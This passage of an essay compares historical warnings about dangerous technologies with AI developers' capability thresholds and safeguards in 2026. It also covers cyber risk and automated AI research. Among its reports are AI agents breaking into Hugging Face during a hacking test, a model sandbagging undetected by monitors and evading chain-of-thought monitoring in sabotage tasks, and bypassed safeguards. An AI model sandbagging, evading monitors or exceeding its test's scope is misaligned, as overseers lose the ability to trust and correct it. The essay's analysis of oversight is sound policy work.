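Anthropic has another threshold, for weapons that nobody has made before. It used to cover models that could significantly help attackers such as moderately resourced teams with expert support. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the definition "to better track the threat model of concern", and it now covers models that could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic recommends that the industry protect such models from well-resourced thieves,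 but it commits itself only to protections "at least as strong as our ASL-3 protections", covering more uses.

### Four months of warnings about cyberattacks

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mostly so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. It warned that criminals could use the model to attack operating systems, banks and other critical infrastructure. No threshold seems to have required the restriction, since the table of thresholds in Anthropic's current policy has no entry for cyberattacks. The company apparently limited the release on its own judgement.

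Anthropic released two successors in June. Mythos 5 again went to selected users, and Fable 5 had more safeguards. The US government believed that someone had found a way around those safeguards and ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably identify them, so it withdrew both models from everyone on 12 June, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* (2026).

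Ten days later the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," their statement read. They advised company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. Their forecast included a rough date, unlike most warnings of the past century, but it left each organisation to decide what to do.

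In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and put stricter controls on the rest. In August, it admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations called in an open letter for cyber defence to become "an immediate leadership priority". They predicted more numerous and more complicated attacks in the months ahead. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*, they also asked leading AI companies to give defenders of critical infrastructure access, money and training. They described a "defenders’ window" in which organisations could use AI to repair old weaknesses before attackers exploited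 them. They did not say when it would close, and signing the letter did not oblige anyone to act.

### What OpenAI had promised to do at "Critical"

By the time of the letter, OpenAI suspected that its unreleased model Astra had crossed Critical, the company's highest cyber threshold. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal.

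In this case, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified them when it wrote the rule in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the new version, noted that the company hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

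On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold and said it "will evolve" its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the framework dated from 2023.

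OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model, Astra, had reached the Critical capability threshold. Astra had solved every problem in a public test of exploiting known flaws. Because it might have seen some of the problems during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 recent ones, and Astra found and exploited two unreported flaws. In work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, initially restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

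Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra, and there is no sign that it had published a revised framework or a Critical standard before the release, so on a strict reading it broke the promise. OpenAI could answer that the controls it imposed in August were the standard, and that it held back whatever did not meet them. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the promise required OpenAI to specify a standard but not to show it to them. On 18 November, OpenAI gave a fuller account of its safeguards for research, internal use and release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

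OpenAI put substantial safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. It encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass tests of its behaviour before staff could use it, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Automated monitors followed the model's reasoning and actions whenever it used tools, and could alert people able to stop it. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, leaving about one in twelve for other safeguards to catch. The previous model refused 59 per cent.

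OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. The monitors did not notice when Astra underperformed deliberately on testers' instructions, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. Astra also broke security rules less often than its predecessor when it was not instructed to break them. But chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main safeguards for a Critical model, works less well on Astra, the first model to need it.

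The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap. OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical at the time, and for High models its framework required protection against a model's own misbehaviour only in large-scale internal use. The agents were taking part in a test, not serving customers, and OpenAI's closest monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. OpenAI learned from this accident that its threshold was too high for one of the dangers it was meant to address.

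### Earlier action under the developers' own rules

The dates look good beside those of most older cases:

| Threshold | Written down | Reached, or no longer ruled out | Safeguards in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (Anthropic) | September 2023 | May 2025 | May 2025, at release |
| Biological weapons, High (OpenAI) | December 2023, reworded April 2025 | July 2025 | July 2025, at release |
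| Cyberattacks, High (OpenAI) | December 2023 | February 2026 | From February 2026, stronger with each later model |
| Cyberattacks, Critical (OpenAI) | December 2023 | August 2026 | Introduced during August 2026, before release in September |
| Cyberattacks (Anthropic) | Not in the current policy | No threshold to reach | Restricted release, April 2026 |

The companies wrote these thresholds down between 19 and 32 months before they needed them, and someone was responsible for checking each new model against them. By the time of the ferret studies, the 2004 list of dangerous experiments was more than seven years old, and funders still didn't have to consult it. OpenAI also made real sacrifices over Astra, including delaying its most important training. It acted on test results, before anyone had used the model in an attack, as Karnofsky's argument predicts. Nobody had to forecast in 2023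 that a model would reach the threshold in August 2026.

The other reading is that the developers wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, judged the results and relaxed the requirements when they became inconvenient. They gave reasons each time, some of them good, but they also decided whether those reasons were good enough. Outsiders can't be sure who does this work. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the Financial Times reported OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the break-in, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

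The frameworks worked fairly well where a developer had described the safeguard beforehand and had the resources to build it. Anthropic, for example, worked on what became its ASL-3 safeguards for more than a year and a half before it needed them. The frameworks worked worst where they required the company to stop. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to stop, which it had never had to keep. OpenAI did not define the standard for restarting until the model that needed it was nearly finished.

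On 30 November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the decision in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for legislation that could bind Anthropic's competitors as well.

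## What separated the prepared cases from the unprepared ones

AI developers reached their thresholds less than three years after writing them down, and they had most of their safeguards ready. Some people with far more time did worse. Cryptographers estimated the cost of a machine for breaking DES 22 years before a campaign group built one, yet DES was still a federal standard when the machine appeared.

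The table compares the cases by what people knew and had arranged beforehand. A party could act alone if it could produce the capability, or defeat the precaution, without anyone else's agreement. A deadline counts as a trigger if a particular body had set it and could enforce it.

| Case | Lead time | Missing piece | Costed estimate | Parties able to act alone | Remedy | Trigger or deadline with an owner | Outcome |
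|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | 11 years (1934–45) | A reaction that releases extra neutrons | No | Two laboratories | Delayed printing | No | Both laboratories published |
| International control of the bomb | 5 years (1944–49) | A tested bomb | Only for the bomb | Two governments | Inspection, untried | No | No agreement |
| Recombinant DNA | Over 3 years (1969–73) | A way to get bacteria to copy spliced DNA | No | A few laboratories | A pause, then containment | NIH, from 1976 | Precautions before any known harm |
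| Mirror bacteria | 10 to 50 years, estimated | A way to build a whole mirror cell | No | Nobody yet | Not making them | No | Still open |
| Heritable gene editing | Under 4 years (2015–18) | A way to check every cell | No | Many fertility laboratories | Waiting | No | Three births |
| Gain-of-function flu research | 7 years (2004–11) | The right genetic changes | No | At least two teams | Review before funding | No | Review only after the experiments |
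| DES | 22 years (1976–98) | Cheap enough chips | Yes | A few governments, later many groups | Longer keys | An owner but no trigger | Still in use when broken |
| MD5 | 12 years (1996–2008) | A practical collision method | Not for a forgery | Every certificate authority | Newer hashes | No | Forged certificates |
| SHA-1 in web certificates | 12 years (2005–17) | A cheaper attack | Yes | Every certificate authority | A newer hash | Browser makers | Chrome stopped accepting it just in time |
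| Post-quantum encryption | 32 years so far (since 1994) | A large quantum computer | In qubits | Unknown | New standards | US agencies | Replacement ready, migration incomplete |
| AI thresholds | 19 to 32 months | More capable models | No | Several developers | Classifiers, restricted release | Each developer | Safeguards at release, weaker rules on stopping |

Of the ten cases that have a result so far, four count as prepared, at least in part: recombinant DNA, SHA-1 certificates, post-quantum encryption and the AI thresholds.

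### Theories of ignored warnings

Much of the writing on ignored warnings is about surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) studied how the US government could read top-secret Japanese codes and still be unprepared when Japan attacked. In a later paper, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to what an enemy will do, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory clues around them. People forget the noise after an attack, so the signals look much clearer than they did at the time.

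If Wohlstetter's explanation carries over to new capabilities, people should fail to prepare when they can't pick out the true warning. That fits the neglect of Ida Noddack's 1934 suggestion that uranium might be splitting, but not most of the other failures. For example, the National Bureau of Standards heard the estimate for breaking DES at its own workshop, and about sixty people knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing.

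In the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, the economist Thomas Schelling thought that a government's surprise usually had many causes, including poorly defined responsibility, an alarm disconnected because it rang too often, and a watchman afraid to wake his superior. Schelling also included dangers "that everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of", which fairly describes He Jiankui's circle of trust. He warned too that planners confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable, as physicists did when they assumed that a nucleus could lose only small pieces.

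In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts put more of the blame on leaders. He argued that they often dismiss correct estimates, so better intelligence can't prevent every failure. One of his examples shows how a false alarm can make this worse. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had lost credibility over the false alarm in May and could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

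In *Surprise Attack*, Betts argues that attacks come as a surprise mainly because political leaders don't believe the warnings. Disbelief explains Fermi's first response to the chain reaction, but it doesn't explain several of the later cases. The NSA had good reason to believe that someone could search a 56-bit key, yet it wanted an even shorter one. The scientists who argued with He Jiankui did so because they believed he might go ahead.

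*Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, written by a former US intelligence officer for The Cipher Brief, gives a different explanation. Analysts issue warnings and policymakers make decisions, but no single office has the authority to turn a warning into a decision. This is one person's judgement after nearly three decades in the job, but it describes gain-of-function research before 2012 very well. A panel had listed the dangerous experiments and funders were deciding which experiments to pay for, but nobody had to check the funding decisions against the list.

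Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins, who study business decisions, call an event a "predictable surprise" if it catches an organisation off guard even though its leaders had all the information they needed to anticipate it. Bazerman concedes in *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* that nobody knew terrorists would use four airliners on 11 September 2001. But the US government knew that terrorists had tried to turn a hijacked airliner into a missile in 1994, and that its airport security was poor. The 2004 list of dangerous experiments gave American funders the same kind of foresight, since it described the results to worry about, though it didn't name ferrets or H5N1.

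Bazerman and Watkins divide the obstacles to action into cognitive, organisational and political ones, and think that if only one kind is removed, the others can still prevent action. One cognitive obstacle is that people mind the harm they cause more than the harm they allow. In an experiment that Bazerman describes, people had to decide whether to vaccinate children against a disease expected to kill 10 in 10,000, and many refused to accept even one death from the vaccine. Companies faced a milder version of this choice when deciding whether to replace SHA-1. They would be cutting off customers with old phones if they dropped it, but any forgery that resulted from keeping it would be committed by someone else.

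This theory has a weakness, which is that almost any failure involves at least one of the three kinds of obstacle, so it can't predict which warnings people will ignore. Bazerman himself doubts that people can always separate failing to notice from noticing and not acting. He said in the Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014) that the answer is "often somewhere in the middle".

### Collingridge's dilemma

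In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, predicted that people could control a technology early in its life but wouldn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

The second half of the dilemma describes DES accurately. After twenty years, banks and equipment makers had invested so much in it that changing was a huge job. The first half doesn't fit, because the need for control was clear while control was still easy. Before DES became a standard, its designers could have lengthened the key, and two critics had already worked out why they should.

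*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against about forty years of cases and finds it often weaker than he thought. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory releases a known pollutant. Regulators have had more trouble when scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, such as chlorofluorocarbons' damage to the ozone layer. By this test DES should have been an easy case, since trying every key was already a familiar attack. It was still hard because an agency with influence over the standard benefited from the weakness.

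The article also argues that risks from scientific research are relatively easy to control, because governments pay for much of the work and the researchers mostly know one another. Its examples include recombinant DNA and gain-of-function flu research. Governments and researchers do have the power to control research, but they use it much less readily than this argument suggests. By the time the article appeared, the US government had paused funding for some of the flu research, but it had earlier paid for the ferret experiments. The article acknowledges that some of the successes it describes may have been luck.

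To keep technology under control, Collingridge recommended keeping several options open, so that society never depends on a single technology that is too hard to change. NIST followed much the same principle when it chose post-quantum algorithms based on different kinds of mathematics.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, was more pessimistic than any of these writers. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argued that no event would ever make it socially acceptable to say that AGI was close and to act accordingly. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people who wait for such an event won't act "until it’s too late to help much, in the best case".

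The argument starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with only 10 per cent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough.

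Yudkowsky argues that people don't want to look foolish, so they glance at one another and see only others trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave. It works even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is.

He gave several reasons why AGI would produce only smoke:

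- Experts feel much the same about a technology until it is nearly finished. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.
- Progress depends on whoever knows most. Everyone else judges by their own knowledge, which is behind.
- Researchers judge difficulty by their present tools, but a few years later a student can often do in a week what once took a whole field.
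- Sceptics can explain away any milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that chess was easier for machines than they had thought.

A panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was far off when Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two made tentative suggestions. He concluded that people who could not answer this question about the next two years had no basis for confidence about the next several decades.

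Some of Yudkowsky's other evidence is weaker. In a survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every occupation within 121 years, but every task within 44. Yudkowsky thought that respondents were giving socially desirable answers. A commenter pointed out that those asked about occupations had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have felt obliged to give a still later date for all occupations. Yudkowsky also cites Fermi's confidence in early 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. But Fermi's doubt was reasonable at the time, and he helped run the experiment that resolved it within weeks.

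The best objection came from another commenter, who noticed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood. Somebody also has to install the alarm before the fire and decide how much smoke should set it off. AI developers did the equivalent when they wrote their capability thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI both strengthened their protections against biological weapons when their tests could no longer rule the danger out, without waiting for confirmation. The browser makers' deadline for SHA-1 worked in a similar way, because the date was already agreed before anyone asked for an extension.

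Yudkowsky is therefore right about signs that people have to interpret after they appear, but too pessimistic if he means that nobody can agree on a sign beforehand. Such an agreement still binds only those who accepted it. In a related point about military plans, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) argues that the promise of an unmistakable warning gives policymakers a false sense of security.

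Yudkowsky expected respectable people to speak up only when the signs had become blatant, very near the end. Events in 2026 partly test that prediction. Intelligence agencies, more than a hundred organisations and the heads of leading AI companies have all publicly expressed alarm, although mostly about particular abilities such as hacking. Their alarm is either evidence against his argument or a sign that the end is near.

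One argument in Yudkowsky's essay applies well beyond AI. He borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers learn that aliens will land in thirty years. Yudkowsky says that anyone who proposes waiting should have a schedule showing what to do and how long before the landing to start, and that without one they are procrastinating. The National Bureau of Standards had no such schedule for DES, although it knew how to strengthen the cipher and roughly how fast computing was getting cheaper.

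### Testing one factor at a time

A long lead time did not ensure preparation. Most users of DES and MD5 delayed, even though they had far more time than the biologists at Asilomar or the AI developers. But a short lead time can leave too little time for a remedy. NIST needed nearly eight years to produce its first post-quantum standards, far longer than AI's progress in cryptanalysis would have allowed.

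Costed estimates did not ensure action either, as DES shows. They had more effect on people who already had a decision to make. The 2015 estimate for SHA-1 ended a request for more time because a deadline was only months away. In 1941 the British estimate for an atomic bomb put the cost much too low and the date too early, but it still persuaded Roosevelt, who was looking for anything that might matter in the war. The DES estimate was much better, but it was unwelcome to the NSA and inconvenient for the chip makers.

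Nearly all the failures had a remedy available. Anyone using MD5 could have switched to another hash, and American funders could have reviewed the flu experiments. Only international control of the bomb depended on a remedy nobody had tried. A remedy is necessary, but its availability is a poor predictor of whether people will use it.

The 1939 secrecy plan failed even though it needed fewer laboratories than Asilomar and would have required little sacrifice from them, so the conditions that seem to have made preparation easier at Asilomar were not enough on their own. According to Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, physicists would have kept their priority, and Szilard proposed a fund to raise young scientists' salaries in compensation for the lost publications. Maurer thinks Joliot worried most that others would publish if he did not. That fear had less force in 1974 because the biologists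 best placed to do the experiments had signed the letter themselves.

Szilard's failure also shows the limits of what a determined advocate can achieve. His obscurity was part of the problem, but better-known scientists failed too. The scientists who warned against heritable editing in 2015 included the inventor of the method and two organisers of Asilomar, and Bohr had access to Roosevelt. Unlike all of them, Berg had colleagues who could have done the dangerous work and had agreed to wait.

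Agreement of that kind doesn't last, so someone eventually has to be able to withhold something the others need. Maurer gives the older example of the Fashion Originators' Guild, whose members made 60 per cent of the good-quality women's clothes sold in the United States in the 1930s. They stopped selling to shops they considered unethical. At least 12,000 retailers cooperated, though more than half of them complained that they had been forced to. The Supreme Court later struck the scheme down under antitrust law.

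NIH had similar power over biologists who needed grants, and browser makers had it over certificate authorities. Gregory Breit's committee had it over American physicists in 1940 because nearly all their papers on nuclear physics went through one journal. Physicists had earlier asked the War Department to impose censorship, and it had told them to do it themselves. Maurer calls the result a spectacular success that helped to keep the bomb from Germany. The case is strong evidence that scientists can keep a secret once someone controls the journals, but the effect on Germany is much less certain.

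Whether anyone can overrule the organizations involved matters more than how many there are. There were many certificate authorities, but a few browser makers could overrule them all by withholding trust from their certificates. In 1939 only two laboratories had to be persuaded, but nobody could overrule either.

The outcomes best match whether someone was responsible for acting when a stated condition was met. The cases that had both someone responsible and a trigger or deadline were the ones that went reasonably well. No one was responsible for the conditions for editing embryos or for the list of flu experiments. An agency reviewed DES every five years but had never said what would make it act.

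This pattern has exceptions. The 1974 moratorium held without an official owner, but only for seven months. OpenAI had a trigger and an owner for its Critical threshold, but had not specified the safeguards in advance. Anthropic made a promise to stop and was responsible for keeping it, but withdrew it when stopping alone no longer seemed worthwhile. A trigger's usefulness therefore depends on the remedy attached to it, and on whether its owner can bear the consequences of that remedy when the time comes.

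### What foreseers can change

People who foresee a capability can estimate what it will cost, test a remedy, set a trigger for action and persuade an institution to take responsibility. They can also set up a place to report work that breaks the rules. These steps are small compared with what may follow. Matthew Porteus considered reporting He Jiankui but did not know where to go, a problem that an office with a phone number and some authority could have solved.

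Scientists can't do much about rivalry, war or the number of people able to act. Rivalry did the most harm. It undermined the secrecy pact and the plan for international control, and it led AI developers to soften their promises. War made secrecy acceptable to American physicists in 1940, but it also gave governments a reason to build the bomb and little time to think about what came next.

The number of people who can use a new capability usually grows because the tools get cheaper, as machines for breaking DES did. Scientists who foresee the capability can't stop this, but they can try to reach an agreement while few people are able to break it. This is the best argument for acting early on limited evidence, and it explains much of the appeal of the proposal not to make mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet.

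About half of the six failures look avoidable by means that the foreseers had. If someone had been required to check the 2004 list, a reviewer would almost certainly have seen the flu experiments in time. A set date for rejecting MD5 certificates would probably have prevented the 2008 forgery, and a reporting office might well have prevented at least one of the three births. It is doubtful that better preparation would have changed DES, because the NSA would have resisted a longer key. A trigger would have done little for the secrecy pact, since Joliot refused to join, and nothing for international control without Stalin's consent.

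### Cloning, a capability that has not arrived

The capabilities in these cases have all arrived, except mirror bacteria and the quantum computer. Human reproductive cloning is a useful check because governments prepared for it and nobody has shown that it has happened.

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Within two weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and many countries later banned the practice. The United Nations tried to write a treaty, but its members could not agree on whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research, and in 2005 they settled for a non-binding declaration. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys by the same general method.

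Technical difficulty and lack of demand seem to have done at least as much as the bans to prevent human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, odds no parent would accept, and few people want a cloned child anyway. The bans alone probably don't explain the absence of cloning, because He Jiankui tried heritable editing despite similar disapproval.

The burden of this preparation is hard to measure in money. People gave up little by not cloning babies. Scientists who wanted to study cloned embryos or stem cells without starting a pregnancy bore more of it, since some of the proposed bans would have covered their work too. Legislators also achieved less than they hoped. *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research clumsy and finds that advances in research readily avoided them. Laws drafted for cloning have since left gaps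 in the regulation of gene editing, as in South Africa.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been wrong, or it may have led people to prevent the disaster. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union's security research institute (EUISS), gives examples of both. Around 1970, Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve, because he projected population growth without accounting for how people would adapt. By contrast, technicians repaired computers that would otherwise have crashed on 1 January 2000, and the ozone layer stopped thinning after governments restricted the chemicals responsible.

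Sceptics have an advantage in such arguments, because most alarming events don't happen in any given year. Betts repeats a story about a British official who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and boasted that he had been wrong only twice. Although he was nearly always right, his forecasts were useless for deciding whether to prepare. But people eventually stop listening to a community that prepares for everything, as they did with Elazar. Precautions are easiest to justify when they are cheap, as with a reporting office, or when they help against more than one danger, as post-quantum encryption did.

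### How much ten cases can bear

Of the ten finished cases, the four with owned triggers were the same four that were prepared. If the four triggers had been assigned to cases at random, the chance of an exact match would have been 1 in 210.

That figure depends heavily on whether recombinant DNA should have the label. Arguably it shouldn't, because NIH took charge only in 1976, after the moratorium and Asilomar. Without that case, the probability that the three remaining labels would all belong to prepared cases by luck is 1 in 30. The table also has six factors to choose from. If each had an independent 1 in 30 chance of matching that well, the chance that at least one would is nearly one in five.

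Even this overstates the evidence, because some cases influenced others. Browser makers had watched the MD5 failure before they set a date for SHA-1, and gene-editing researchers consciously imitated Asilomar. Someone who already knew the outcomes also chose the cases and filled in the table. One clear counterexample can show that a factor is not enough by itself, but ten cases can't show how much any factor improves the odds of preparation.

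The better evidence for owned triggers is in the details of the cases. People who lacked one described what they were missing, as Porteus did, and funders began reviewing gain-of-function experiments once they had a duty to. Physicists began keeping their fission results secret within weeks of getting a committee, though the war had also changed their minds. NIH's grants and the browsers' warnings are similar evidence for the power to withhold something that others need. Lead time and costed estimates are only aids that help an institution already obliged to decide.

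Rivalry remains the factor most likely to override the others. Organisations have reviewed an experiment, replaced a hash function or restricted a product when a trigger was met and someone was responsible for acting on it. But in the ten cases, no organisation stopped for long under its own rule while its rivals carried on.

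## Automated AI research: a threshold forecast but not yet reached

An AI developer that stops while its rivals carry on has the most to lose if those rivals are building AI that can do AI research, because they could use it to get further ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic are both working towards systems that do the work of leading AI researchers and so help build their own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Nobody has demonstrated such a system, but on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

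### How the developers define it

Anthropic's threshold concerns the company's rate of AI progress, not what a particular model can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives two conditions for reaching it. Anthropic must observe or expect its AI's capabilities to be improving twice as fast as they ever did for a sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the speedup comes from AI doing research rather than from extra computing power or some other input.

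OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In December 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex had not reached High.

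*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its announcement on "what we expect from future models". The day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the policy counts expected progress. This is sensible, since a trigger that requires the finished capability leaves no time to prepare.

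### The evidence from Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to harder research.

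Outsiders can't easily narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, though METR could still publish its overall conclusions. METR does not appear to have been hoping for this result, since its team had not expected much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

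Anthropic may have recognised the change late. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, in which case Anthropic announced the crossing almost four months late.

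Doubling the pace of progress would require speeding up the researchers by much more than two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, explains why. Progress comes from more computing power and from better software. Suppose each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Software must then improve three times as fast for the total to double:

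½ + (½ × 3) = 2

Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the improvement in software. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra puts the speed-up needed today at perhaps ten times.

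Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure. This is weak confirmation, because people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Cotra's figure is also very uncertain, as she says, because it depends on assumptions about how much labour and experiments matter.

### OpenAI's research intern

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It did not say in the report whether the intern met OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, although the descriptions of the intern and that level are similar.

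By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The agents did little high-level planning, and people still chose the research priorities. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that in October the agents completed unaided an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

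These figures show rapid progress, but an intern is still far from a leading researcher. A success rate on assigned tasks doesn't measure whether a system can choose a good research question or recognise that an experiment is a waste of time. Even success rates are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

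### Forecasts for 2027, and reasons for a later date

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has brought its dates forward throughout 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Replacing the best researchers is harder than replacing engineers, so their expectations changed by more than the difference in dates.

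The forecasters' main new evidence was METR's estimate for Anthropic, so their forecast and METR's finding are not independent. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.4 than to 2, both are much less convincing.

Some researchers expect progress to slow because the recent gains came from greatly expanding reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of how long a task AI can complete, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. After that, developers can't expand it much faster than their total computing power. The same analysis still gave a median estimate of three years to artificial general intelligence.

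Experiments are another possible bottleneck. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that the Los Alamos physicists would not have built the bomb in half the time if they had thought twice as fast, because they also had to wait for uranium and plutonium. AI researchers similarly wait for computing power. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

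A more basic objection is that language models are a dead end. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a growing number of researchers believe this and want new designs. The objection is less persuasive now that language models are solving open problems in mathematics, though those successes don't show that the models can run a research programme.

### What the companies have prepared

Developers dealt with the biology and cyber thresholds largely by blocking dangerous requests and restricting who could use a model. Neither measure does much about automated AI research, because the developer is the main user. Anthropic's pause on general releases, announced on 30 November, has the same limitation, since a company can use an unreleased model for its own research.

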